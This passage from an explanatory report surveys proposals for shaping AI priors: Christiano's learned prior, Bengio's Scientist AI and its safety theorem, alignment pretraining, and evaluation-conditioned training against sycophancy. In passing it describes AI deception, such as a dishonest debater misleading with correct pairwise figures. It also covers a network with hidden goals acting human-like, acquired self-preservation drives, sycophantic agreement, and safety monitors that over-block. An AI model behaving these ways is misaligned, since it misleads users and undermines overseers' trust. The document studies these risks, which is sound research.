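| Total after 50 days | 10.9 | 13.7 |
| Total after 100 days | 18.5 | 17.4 |

After 50 days the method picks A, so the council doesn't close a dry road whenever the café is shut for a holiday. After about 86 days it would switch to B, so the prior only delays that mistake unless somebody writes a third text to explain that both floods and holidays empty the car park. People can do this because they can read B and see what is wrong with it.

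Picking one text also discards information. After 50 days, B still has 13% of the two texts' combined weight. Christiano wanted to keep the whole distribution, but the concrete versions all seem to search for a single best text, according to *Notes on Learning the Prior*.

### Texts too large to check

The proposal remains theoretical. Beth Barnes, who worked on it under the name "imitative generalisation", said in an interview that researchers had no version "that actually seems like it would work", though she thought the direction was right.

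The main difficulty is that Z might be as long as a library, since it would have to hold about as much knowledge as a large network to compete with one. People can use a library to answer one question by reading only the relevant pages. Judging prior(Z) is much harder, because it is the probability that everything in the library is true. If a text makes 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000, but if the statements are 1,000 ways of making the same claim, the chance is about 99%. Real texts fall between these extremes, and a reader who can weigh only a few statements at a time cannot tell where.

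Checking the statements in pairs doesn't solve this. For example, three statements about the roll of a four-sided die might each be true for two faces. If they are true for faces 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, any two of them are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last statement is instead true for 2 and 3, each pair still has a probability of 1/4, but the three can never all be true. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a similar example to show how a dishonest AI debater could cite correct figures for every pair to support a false estimate for the whole.

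Geoffrey Irving, who studied the problem in 2022, also ruled out sorting the statements into independent groups. A language model can turn "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" into "ripe tomatoes are usually red" through many small changes. Each sentence is closely related to the ones next to it, so there is no natural place to divide them. Irving and Rohin Shah hoped that a better understanding of such failures would allow safety margins, or show that every misleading argument has a short rebuttal.

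About a year after proposing the plan, Christiano changed his mind about part of it. He thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network, and Irving expected that Z might end up as the network's weights. Reading Z would then be the same task as interpreting the network, which Lindsey's team has found difficult to do completely. Shah had a separate worry, that a network imitating people could have goals of its own and give human-like answers only while doing so served those goals.

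### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a system that keeps many explanations in play. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. It would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates causal theories to explain the data. The other, a neural network, approximates the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is:

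P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(answer | question, theory)

If two theories are equally probable and only one predicts that an action will cause harm, the system should report a 50% chance of harm. A conventionally trained network could learn either theory, since both fit the data, and be confident in the wrong one.

Bengio and colleagues propose a prior in which a theory's weight falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down, as in the Solomonoff prior, but they leave open which language to write it in. A later version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), asks for a prior that is "broad and epistemically neutral", such as one that favors short causal models. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio spoke of a fairly flat prior. A prior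 that falls exponentially with length is far from flat, and requiring a prior to be neutral doesn't settle which language to use.

The flood example shows how this differs from Christiano's approach. The two texts are about equally long, so a prior based on length alone would hardly distinguish them. A person prefers the rain rule because of what they know about rivers. Scientist AI would have to use other data to find a general theory of rivers to which the rain rule adds little length.

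Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable for the same reason that scientific theories are. Short theories tend to break the world into simple mechanisms with a few causes each, and the system would express them in words or mathematics. A user could ask for more detail about any step. The network's quick answers would still be opaque, much as a physicist can't fully explain an intuition about how water will flow. If nobody finds a compact theory for some subject, the system might use another network's parameters as its "theory".

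The design also changes the training data so that measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations are recorded as facts, and everything else is recorded as something somebody said. A page from the Flat Earth Society becomes evidence that the society made a claim, and the claim itself becomes a hypothesis. Users can then ask for the probability that a claim is true, rather than getting a prediction of what people would say about it. The 2026 version also doesn't start from a pretrained language model, because Bengio's teams worry that a model trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They therefore give up the entire learned prior, including whatever is useful in it.

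To keep "X is true" separate from "people say X", the system must consider the truth of X as a possible cause whenever somebody asserts X. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be the best explanations, because one fact can account for what many people say. This assumption favours simpler explanations, and they acknowledge that it needs testing. When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned that the meanings of such statements might drift.

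### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose errors let harmful outputs past the system's own safety check. Group all possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the network's weights are random, and let C be the most that training can multiply the share in a group. Then at every stage of training:

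P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C · R

The proof is short, but showing that C and R are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because the predictor learns from a fixed dataset and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. For R, they imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to miss the danger at 100 points in each user's conversations. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

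Random networks in the seven-input experiment kept producing the same simple functions, which is a reason to doubt that errors are close to independent. One simple rule, such as treating a whole type of conversation as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also argue that widespread errors would raise a predictor's loss and so move it to another group. But R is the worst share in any group, so moving the predictor doesn't necessarily make R smaller. In their appendix, they acknowledge that dangerous predictors may stop being rare if harmful errors follow common patterns of variation among networks. They have not yet shown that R is small for any specific threat.

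In 2025 Bengio's team also replied to the malign prior argument, saying that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer and so less probable. This doesn't answer Christiano's version, in which nobody has to write the agenda into the theory. The team said that the threat needed more research.

Other critics doubt that the system would lack goals. In 2025 the team wrote that Scientist AI would have no awareness of its own situation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that a powerful generator of hypotheses will probably form some about itself. The 2026 design allows for this, because the predictor explicitly models the effects of releasing its predictions. Its safety now depends on how training works instead of on the predictor's ignorance. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* is more pessimistic and expects the same kinds of alignment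 failure as in agents.

The programme has money and a more precise design, but its central claims remain untested. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The 2026 paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims but provides no finished algorithm, and its accuracy results hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Bengio told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that in the short term, a predictor without goals could improve the monitors that companies already run around their agents. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

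### Changing what a model reads

Developers can also try to improve the learned prior by choosing the pretraining data. Askin and colleagues showed in their artificial world that this data can affect how far later misalignment spreads. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on ordinary language by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI increased it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

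Removing text has a different effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material about biological threats out of the pretraining data of models of the same size. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the subject, but they could still use dangerous information if a prompt contained it. Filtering was useful because it removed knowledge, but it did not teach the models to refuse.

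A developer can also train a model on documents about its intended character before teaching it how to respond to users. Anthropic's constitution describes a stage in which Claude continues to predict whole documents, including synthetic stories about Claude. Such training could matter most where later examples don't settle a question, such as whether an assistant is careful because it cares about people or because it fears criticism. The constitution doesn't report how much this stage changes Claude's behaviour.

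A model might instead learn from such documents that its developers want AI to appear well behaved. Tests that resemble the documents would not reveal the difference. The effect persisted through later training, which is some evidence of a deeper change, but the model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Developers who prefer to intervene later can use a KL penalty to keep fine-tuning narrow, although in the medical experiments the general misalignment came back once researchers removed the penalty.

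### Telling the model who is checking

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training prompt with a description of the evaluator whose feedback the model is learning from. They leave the pretraining data and the flawed feedback unchanged. When people use the model, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training. The researchers hope the model has learned to satisfy whichever evaluator the label describes.

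In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political writing from four slanted perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, with each text labeled with its perspective. At test time, the label specified an unbiased perspective, which the model had never seen in training.

The other experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model says whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

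| | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| Model says "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, so it averaged 1. A model that isn't given s therefore loses nothing, on average, by agreeing with everybody, but one that is given s does better by correcting users when s is below 1. The label gave s as a percentage of its maximum, from 33% to 100%, and the researchers tested the model at 0%.

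They compared models trained with correct labels, no labels and shuffled labels. The shuffled labels control for the effect of extra text in the prompt.

| | Before training | No label | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong agreement with the user | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on the addition task | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

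Shuffled labels did not help, so the models were using the information in the correct labels. In the political experiment, correct labels recovered a little less than half of the even-handedness lost through training on the biased data. The original model, before training on this data, was more even-handed but refused more often. A Claude model graded these answers and a closely related one had written the training data, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

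The improvement on addition was larger but less reliable. Three of the nine training runs failed, and those models kept their original tendency to agree. The task was also easier in one respect, because s was below 1 in half of the training range, so the reward already favoured honest answers there. A label of 0% only extended a trend the model had seen, whereas no training example came from an unbiased writer.

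Harris and colleagues base their argument on simplicity bias. If the mistakes in feedback are scattered, the intended behaviour may be the simplest rule that roughly fits, and a pretrained model may learn it despite the mistakes. But "agree with the user" is also a simple rule, and it gets high reward when evaluators are suggestible, so simplicity bias makes the problem worse when errors are systematic in this way. The label is supposed to make "satisfy the evaluator described here" an even simpler rule, one that covers both good and bad evaluators. In the three failed runs, the model's existing prior evidently had more influence than the label.

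A capable model might also infer that no perfect evaluator exists and ignore the label. Harris and colleagues reply, though they remain unsure, that a label only has to give some information about how the model will be judged, and that training gives the model an incentive to take labels seriously. The method also makes good behaviour depend on the prompt, since wrong agreement rose again when the label described a more suggestible evaluator.

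### Practices for developers

These proposals suggest some habits that don't require solving the whole problem. Researchers have tried all of them on a small scale.

| Practice | Tried so far | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| State the assumptions | Small models with explicit priors, such as the film recommender | Readable theories or background texts for general systems |
| Compare several priors | Statistical models with a manageable list of hypotheses | Weighing all plausible theories in Scientist AI |
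| Test where the data run out | Probes and fine-tuning studies, mostly on small or open models | Similar tests of how leading models understand approval or harm |
| Act cautiously when plausible priors disagree | The pessimistic imitator, in a toy simulation | A safety check on the actions of powerful agents |

Developers can compare priors by repeating a calculation with different reasonable starting weights and checking whether the conclusion changes. For the coin that might have two heads, the forecast after ten heads in a row ranges from 0.55 to 0.96, depending on the starting weight. After twenty heads, the same starting weights all give forecasts above 0.995. A developer who saw how much the forecast depended on the prior after ten heads would know to collect more data.

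More data of the same kind won't help if the hypotheses make the same predictions about it. Comparing priors still shows where the predictions differ, so the developer can test those cases. For the flooded road, a single holiday would be more informative than another month of ordinary days. But priors chosen by the same people may all leave out the same possibility, and comparing them would not reveal it.

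Sometimes the system has to act before anyone can run that test. On a dry holiday, text A gives a flood a probability of 10% and text B gives it 95%. With their weights after 50 days, the average is 21%. The council could act on that figure, or it could close the road whenever any plausible text predicts a flood. Bengio and colleagues favour the second kind of rule for dangerous actions. Their system would block such an action if it were harmful under any plausible reading of the safety rules. Somebody still has to set the threshold for what counts as plausible. If it is too low, almost every action will count as harmful under some hypothesis, and people will stop using the system because it blocks too much.

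The 2026 design also withholds any answer whose release would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more. For example, if releasing an answer raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by 0.70, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. Bengio and colleagues point out that this assumes withholding is the safe choice. A flood warning system that issued no warning whenever its hypotheses disagreed could leave drivers on a road that was about to flood.
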